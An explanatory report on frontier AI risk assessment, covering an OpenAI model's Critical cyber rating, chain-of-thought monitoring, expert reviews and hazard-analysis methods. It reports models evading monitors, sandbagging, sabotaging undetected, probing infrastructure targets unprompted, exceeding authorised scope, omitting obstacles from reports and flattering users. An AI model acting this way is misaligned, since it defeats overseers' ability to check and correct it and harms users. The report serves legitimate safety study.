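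However, "cannot rule out" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, and readers cannot tell which. The developer also has less reason to find out, since it has already added the safeguards that a positive finding would require. That becomes a problem as the model approaches the next threshold, because the developer may not know how far the model is past the previous one.

Precaution is easier when the developer already knows which safeguards to add. When a model reaches the Critical capability level, OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first faced this requirement in August 2026.

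### GPT-6 Astra from warning to release

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Other work could continue under monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

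By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. Those two flaws are stronger evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised them. In expert-led assessments, Astra also escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

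OpenAI concluded on the same day that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The evidence on misuse included a test in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made five independent attempts at those rates, the chance of at least one success would be about 36 per cent with Astra and 93 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was considerably harder to trick, but the remaining risk meant that OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It added filters, investigations of suspicious accounts and stricter refusals for users it considered high-risk.

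OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. In another simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra therefore still misbehaved in some ordinary work.

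OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) originally gave too little context for these results. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which tests it had built after training and how the test based on the breach related to training. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers while letting defenders find and fix flaws, provided that OpenAI vets users well and nobody steals their accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.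 Users of ChatGPT and Codex might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but flagged tasks that developers run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it apparently released Astra without publishing a new version. It described the safeguards it had chosen for Astra, but it was deciding what a Critical model needed in the same weeks that it was judging whether Astra was ready. It could therefore have fitted the standard to the safeguards it already had.

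### The dispute over Astra's reasoning

The release decision relied partly on monitors that read Astra's chain of thought. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought this suggested that evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

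Some researchers suspected that Astra's design was to blame. NDTV Profit cited reports suggesting that the model used "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some reasoning from written text into internal calculations. If a model works out part of a plan this way, a monitor reading the text may see only the result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, warned that taking the technique further could make the chain of thought useless for oversight. He said the investigation had relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning, and asked OpenAI to publish more about the design and arrange an independent assessment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

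Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and said the design change was more limited than some reports implied. But he agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting less reliable, for reasons that did not depend on design changes.

Both sides therefore accept that monitoring is becoming less reliable but disagree about how much the design contributes. OpenAI could test this by training two otherwise similar models, one with the new design and one without, and comparing how often each evades the same monitors. Without such a comparison or details of the design, outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

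The loss of monitorability matters to the release decision whatever its cause. OpenAI argues that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, and that monitoring provides a second layer of protection. These layers are not fully independent, because a model that can hide its intentions from monitors could also look better behaved than it is. OpenAI saw most of the evasion after instructing Astra to evade monitoring, so the results show that the model can do this but are much weaker evidence that it would do so on its own. OpenAI's decision is defensible on that evidence, but the same decision would be hard to justify for a later model that began evading monitors without instructions.

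### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but shelved it in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

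OpenAI's largest concern with Astra was an ability that attackers might exploit, and it could restrict that ability to vetted users. Vetting would reduce the risk from GPT-6.1 Astra much less, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm while working for someone with good intentions. Monitoring could stop some of those actions, but OpenAI would have been relying on it to correct a known fault in the model. This difference probably explains why OpenAI restricted Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders have less evidence about the decision to withhold, since companies usually publish a system card only when they release a model.

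OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, with a system card dated 17 November 2026. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. No model OpenAI had previously released met the High level for self-improvement. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and adjusted its refusals in response.

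thezvi argues that similar scores on the alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater awareness of tests supports his inference. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. But Astra had already been harder to monitor than its predecessor, and the further decline did not prevent this release.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

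Companies also keep some models for internal use or a few outside users, sometimes for reasons other than danger. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, but Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind.

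In November, Axios reported that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most advanced models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources. They described models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests in which the systems were difficult or even impossible to control.

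Some staff thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, offering advanced systems only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. A company might, for example, let mathematicians submit problems and receive proofs without giving them a general-purpose agent. This would limit misuse by outsiders, but the model could still misbehave while working on the proofs.

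Several other outlets, including Business Standard, covered the same claims, but they all relied on Axios and so don't independently confirm them. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people may not represent the thousands who work at the two companies. Still, part of their account matches what OpenAI has published about its models' growing ability to evade monitors. Axios also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

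An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training a recent model to strengthen its security. The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's warning about internal models, since OpenAI had never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity. A company that can't trust a model's behaviour or the model's account of its reasoning has to rely on containment or stop using the model. In the replies these outlets reported, neither company specified what evidence would make it stop.

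## What experts in other fields contribute

A developer's machine-learning staff know how to train a model and score its answers, but many questions in a risk assessment lie outside their field and cannot be answered by testing the model alone. Judging whether troubleshooting advice would rescue a failed experiment requires knowledge of laboratory practice. A psychiatrist can better judge whether a comforting reply would calm a person with mania or make the episode worse. The chance that a scam succeeds depends on how criminals choose their victims and how banks respond, and the damage from a cyberattack on a hospital depends on how long its staff can work without computers.

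Ziosi and colleagues describe planning as the stage that determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and whom it consults. Ignorance at that stage affects later stages, because staff do not write tests for harms they have not thought of. Structured methods from safety engineering can help staff search for hazards, but they still need to know the field. A company can hire specialists as well as consult them, because here it needs their knowledge rather than their independence.

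### Virologists as test writers

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can troubleshoot practical laboratory work with viruses. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* attributes the study to the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. The researchers developed the test's 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

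The questions cover "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge", according to the study as quoted by eWeek. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. For example, a virologist might look at a dish of cells and see that they are dying for a reason unrelated to the virus. A machine-learning engineer would struggle to write a question about this, or to tell a plausible wrong answer from the right one.

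*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists scored 22.1 per cent on average when they took the test with internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent. It beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions in their own specialties.

An average of 22 per cent seems low for people answering questions about their own work. Strict scoring may explain part of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives VCT results as exact-match accuracy, so a partly correct answer earns no credit. People who judged each statement correctly 75 per cent of the time would get full credit on only about 24 per cent of questions with five statements (0.75⁵). The average might also be low because some specialists would dispute the official answers. In a real laboratory, they could ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.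 The result therefore shows that o3 was better than most specialists at answering these questions, but it doesn't establish that o3 was better at virology.

Newer models have kept a large lead over the human experts, and more than one developer now has such a model. Beam, a language model, scored 52 per cent on the text-only questions, against 21.1 per cent for the experts, and tied for third among 13 models. Its score is not directly comparable with o3's because it leaves out the questions with images.

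The virologists focused the test on diagnosing failed experiments, a real obstacle that an ordinary biology exam might miss. But a written test can still overstate how much a model would help a beginner in the lab, as the trial with 153 novices suggested.

For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to work through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model trained to answer even harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave real help with a step and where it gave only a summary. Experts can recognise useful advice better than novices can, but they may have forgotten what novices find difficult, so these scores cannot replace a trial with real novices.

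### Biologists as forecasters

Specialists can also estimate how likely a disaster is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

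These figures give a developer an estimate of how much an ability matters in the outside world, which a VCT score cannot provide. However, experts in a field are not necessarily good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions of the novice trial's result. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

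One trial is a small test of forecasting skill, but it suggests a sensible division of work, in which virologists identify the steps where a novice would fail and practised forecasters can help turn that knowledge into probabilities. The forecasters in the study also expected that if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

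### Clinicians as judges of answers

OpenAI used experts on a larger scale in its 2025 work on mental health. In September, it had a network of over 90 physicians in 30 countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October, the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 of them had contributed over the previous few months by writing ideal responses, analysing and rating the models' answers, and advising on the general approach.

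Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. They compared an updated GPT-5, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT on 3 October, with GPT-4o, an older model.

| Type of conversation | Responses in the comparison | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
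| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

OpenAI's headline figure, given in the same sentence as the number of experts, was a larger fall of 65 to 80 per cent in responses that did not fully meet its standards. That figure is the company's own estimate, and it compares the update with the August version of GPT-5 rather than with GPT-4o. The clinicians' figures are better evidence of clinical quality because clinicians are trained to judge it. But they are still relative changes, and without the starting rates a reader cannot tell whether undesired answers fell from 40 per cent to about 20 or from 4 per cent to about 2. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations, so the rates before and after the update would not describe ordinary use.

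The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, a reliability OpenAI describes as fair. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and how much depends on how often clinicians reject responses. If two clinicians each rejected half of the responses at random, they would agree 50 per cent of the time, so 75 per cent agreement would be halfway from chance to perfect. If each rejected only 20 per cent at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent would be about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

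The work led OpenAI to train the model to recognise distress, avoid confirming delusions and direct people towards help, and to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Outside evidence supports part of the claimed improvement. A team from the child-safety non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

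Medical knowledge also affects estimates of how many people are at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, because the people most vulnerable to constant validation include anyone prone to delusional thinking, which studies suggest could be 5 to 15 per cent of the population. OpenAI had counted people who already showed signs of illness, whereas the clinicians were also considering those who might become ill. Most people prone to delusional thinking will not come to harm, but a developer that considers only those who already show signs of illness could miss a chance to prevent harm to others.

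### How user ratings outweighed testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite a conflict between expert judgement and the company's own measurements. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

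Before the release, the automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh those impressions against favourable test results. It relied on the test results and completed the release on 25 April. Three days later it began restoring an earlier version.

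OpenAI and three of its employees give different accounts of how specific the warning was. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But the employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than a vague feeling.

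The users' ratings were poor evidence on this question. A person who is becoming delusional may like an answer that confirms the delusion and come back for more, so the harm can raise the ratings. A psychologist might have spotted this flaw before the test began. But the testers were OpenAI's own model designers, so the episode is only indirect evidence for consulting outside specialists. It also does not show that a company should stop whenever a tester feels uneasy. That would require knowing how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

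OpenAI could have followed up on the testers' doubts by taking a few hundred conversations in which the user was wrong or upset and comparing how often the old and new versions agreed with them. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a release over behavioural problems on qualitative evidence alone, even if the A/B results look good. It has not said how strong that evidence must be.

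Restoring the earlier version did not fully fix the problem, because it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why tone can be a safety issue, although they do not show how many of the crises sycophancy caused.

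Some effects appear only after weeks of use, and social scientists have methods for studying them. In 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers worked with specialists in human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. They had been concerned about a new humanlike voice, but it made no difference. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either explanation is a reason not to treat more frequent use as proof that an update is good for people.

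### Where experts enter the process

Experts can influence an assessment when a company chooses risks, writes tests, judges answers or makes a decision. They have the most influence when the company is choosing risks or making a decision, but in these cases they worked mostly on writing tests and judging answers.

| Point in the process | What an expert can affect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Whether the company looks for a harm at all | OpenAI staff raised risks to vulnerable users in 2020, but in early 2025 the company was not searching conversations for signs of distress |
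| Writing tests | What the test measures and which answers count as good | Virologists helped write the VCT, and clinicians helped OpenAI build mental health tests |
| Judging answers | Whether a particular response is useful or harmful | Clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses |
| Deciding | Whether a product goes ahead | OpenAI's well-being advisers could object but not prevent a release |

The 2020 warning came from Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. She tested how the company's technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI restricted some uses after an internal debate, but it had no system to look for this kind of harm when ChatGPT became popular.

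OpenAI's later process for sensitive conversations still brings in outside experts fairly late. The company first defines the problem and begins to measure it, and the experts review its definitions and policies in the third of five steps. They can correct the definitions, but the company has already chosen the problem. The VCT's virologists joined earlier, during the design of the test, but they worked with outside researchers rather than within a developer's own process.

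Advisers have the least power over the final decision. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of specialists in psychology, medicine and related fields. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy use. The company wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". It had already consulted some members individually about parental controls, and their advice influenced which controls it built first and how it worded alerts to parents.

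That same month, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Council members unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January 2026, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources. They warned of emotional dependence and of minors gaining access, but OpenAI told them it was going ahead. At one point, its age-prediction system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to erotic conversations.

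OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, who saw little profit in return for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Staff also objected, and there were technical problems. The advisers may have contributed to the result, but their unanimous opposition in January had not been enough to stop the plan.

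Hiring specialists could involve them earlier, provided they stay and have a say in planning. The Irish Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left within a year of joining (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*).

### Objections to using outside experts

An unreleased model may contain trade secrets or reveal weaknesses that attackers could use, so companies have reason to limit what outsiders see. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications. These terms let experts give informed advice but also give the company control over what they can tell the public. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published exempts academic work based on the publicly released version of a model, so some specialists could repeat their tests after release and publish the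 results.

In biology, a test can itself be dangerous if its questions or answers teach people how to cause harm. The VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes further tests that it does not publish, including one on human pathogens. Developers can still use unpublished tests, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the one on pathogens, but fewer people can check whether the questions are sound.

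Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer. As a rough example, if two clinicians each spent ten minutes on each of 1,800 responses, the work would take 600 hours and, at $200 an hour, cost $120,000. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading system. Long laboratory trials cost far more, so a company has to reserve them for the most serious questions.

Expert review can take too long to repeat for every model update. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing its methods for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the models. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, and a full review of every candidate version would have delayed those updates considerably. But experts can do much of the slow work in advance. Clinicians can write test conversations and standards for judging the answers,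 and staff can then run the test on each new version. OpenAI already uses tests from its physician network this way. The experts would need to return when a result was unclear or people began using the model differently.

Experts also disagree, as the clinicians' ratings show, and a company that reports only the majority view hides useful information. If three in four clinicians think a response is safe and one thinks it could worsen a crisis, the developer should find out why before training the model to give that response more often. Discussion can resolve some differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, forecasts of biological risk moved closer after people saw the trial's results and each other's estimates. Where disagreement remains, the developer can treat it as uncertainty and choose the more cautious response.

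Many specialists know little about AI models, so they may overestimate a model's abilities after an impressive answer or underestimate them after a poor prompt. The gpt-oss review addressed this by having OpenAI run the experiments, which needed equipment and skills that few outsiders have, while the assessors examined its methods and evidence. OpenAI changed parts of the process in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Machine-learning staff could likewise bring out a model's full ability while virologists and clinicians judge what that ability means.

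The hardest objection to answer is that the company selects its own experts. It can pick people who are likely to agree, pay them, choose the questions and decide which findings to publish. OpenAI says its payments to outside assessors never depend on the results, and some assessors decline payment. Its own advisers opposed erotic chats, which shows that selecting experts does not guarantee their agreement. But the public learned about that opposition from unnamed sources rather than from OpenAI.

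People the company did not choose may reach a different conclusion. In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A developer could make its own experts' advice more credible by letting them publish their recommendations, including any dissent, and replying in writing before releasing the product.

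## Methods borrowed from safety engineering and risk analysis

Developers can have a virologist judge one step of an attack or a clinician judge one answer, but they also have to work out how the model, its safeguards and the people around it could fail together. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have worked on that kind of problem for decades and have well-established methods for it. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers and researchers have so far made limited use of these methods.

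### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person, organisation or program that makes decisions about something else. It issues control actions, such as approving a change or stopping a model, and learns the results through feedback. If a stop order arrives late, or the person giving it has old information, an accident can happen even though nothing has broken. Methods that list the ways each part can fail, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), tend to miss such accidents.

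Analysts begin by deciding which losses matter, where the system's boundary lies, and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, showing who controls what and which feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask how each control action could create a hazard. Finally, they work out why a controller might act that way and turn the answers into safety requirements.

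For a company whose staff can stop a coding assistant, the third step might produce these results:

| How the stop command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The assistant deletes files outside its project, and each team assumes another will stop it |
| Someone gives it at a harmful moment | Staff stop the assistant halfway through moving a database, leaving both copies incomplete |
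| It comes too late | The files are gone before the command reaches the assistant |
| It does not last long enough | Staff suspend the assistant but restart it before they have found the cause |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a full description of an unsafe control action: the controller, the control action, the way it goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard. "The assistant was not stopped in time" leaves out most of these. A more useful entry would be "The security team gives the stop command too late, after the assistant has gained access to other projects, which exposes those projects' files to deletion." The company can then ask what the security team could see and how long its decision took.

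The assistant may be doing what its training taught it to do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes this point about AI systems. It also warns that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to overcome because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

Researchers were asking AI practitioners about these methods before frontier safety frameworks existed. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani and colleagues interviewed practitioners about how they assessed social and ethical risks. They spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it. Participants described how they would apply the methods to a machine-learning system they had already assessed. Interviews like these can show whether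 a method makes sense to practitioners, but not whether it would find hazards they had missed.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) went further by applying both methods to AI image generators. The analysts, none of whom had ten years' experience in safety engineering, relied on what people told them in interviews and workshops. They called their work a proof of concept and thought experienced safety engineers and the systems' developers could improve it.

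### A hazard analysis of a whole AI company

By 2026 researchers were applying STPA to frontier developers. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They based the company on public documents and assumed it already had sandboxes, monitoring and human review. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

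Their control structure has three controllers (the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent itself), which all act directly or indirectly on the company's code. One unsafe control action they highlight is a stop command that comes after the agent has already done harm. In one scenario, staff recognise the problem but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, a warning waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the person who could act.

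The second scenario resembles what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, when the leaders handling a security incident did not know that agents had been using a message board. Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June, before the breach, so they did not base the scenario on it. However, delayed or missing information contributes to many accidents, so the resemblance is only modest evidence that the method can predict particular failures.

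They also used a related method to check developers' published policies for gaps, and found about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the policies described the power to pause or restrict a model without naming who held it. They named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could similarly reduce it. The companies may have assigned these roles privately, but outsiders cannot check whether the right person acted if the published policies don't identify that person.

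Carlucci and colleagues used a third method to look for ways ordinary work could weaken good safeguards. A company might upgrade its coding agent overnight but leave its monitors adjusted to the old one. Engineers might read the agent's explanation of a change before the code, and then look for confirmation of the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over months, staff could also come to use the agent's own code and tests as the standard for judging its later work.

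These patterns are all plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data to check whether they occur. The third method also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the safeguards, which is a serious limitation now that some models can evade monitors when testers push them to. Different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues therefore present their results as candidates for a company to investigate and do not rank them by likelihood or severity.

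### Multiplying estimates along a chain of events

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a harm is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of two of its main tools, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works.

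Suppose that criminals attempt a certain kind of cyberattack 100 times a year, and that each attack has three steps. They have a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, a 0.2 chance of then gaining control of it, and a 0.1 chance of then causing serious damage. The expected number of successful attacks is

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 a year.

If an AI model raises the second probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the expected number of successes doubles to two a year. If each success costs $3 million, the expected loss rises from $3 million to $6 million a year.

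The second and third probabilities apply only to attackers who have completed the earlier steps. If an analyst instead used the chance that a randomly chosen attacker could cause serious damage, the result could be far too low, because attackers who have taken control of a network are likely to be more skilled than average.

Errors also multiply. If each of the three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. If all three estimates were three times too high, criminals would succeed only once in 27 years. If all three were too low, the first probability still could not exceed 1, so the upper limit is 100 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 successes a year. A developer that reported only "one a year" would hide this range.

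This worst case occurs only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, some would usually cancel out. Analysts can account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each step from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and records how often each result occurs. But errors are often related. For example, an expert who overestimates attackers' skill may overestimate all three probabilities.

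AI's effects on the steps are also likely to be related, since an AI model that helps attackers gain control of a network may help with the other steps too. If it doubled all three probabilities, the expected number of successes would rise from one to eight. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and rarely justify doing so. Checking this assumption is laborious, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45.

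Comparisons can be more reliable than totals. In the example, doubling the second probability doubles the number of successes, whether there was originally one a year or one every 27 years, if the other factors stay the same. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident about which step to defend without knowing how many attacks will succeed.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management. The risk model for each kind of attack multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To calculate the chance of success, the researchers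 divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

In one study, researchers first used past incidents and other security data to estimate the risk from attackers who had no significant help from AI. They then asked how each factor in the estimate would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a test made up of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws.

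For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, the team used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise the estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so a full set was 50 such estimates in each round.

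Because this process takes weeks or months, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate the experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each one. A human expert then looked for implausible estimates.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems available in October 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase. The estimates were even higher for a future system able to solve every task in both tests. AI affected the number of attacks, their success and the damage they caused. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

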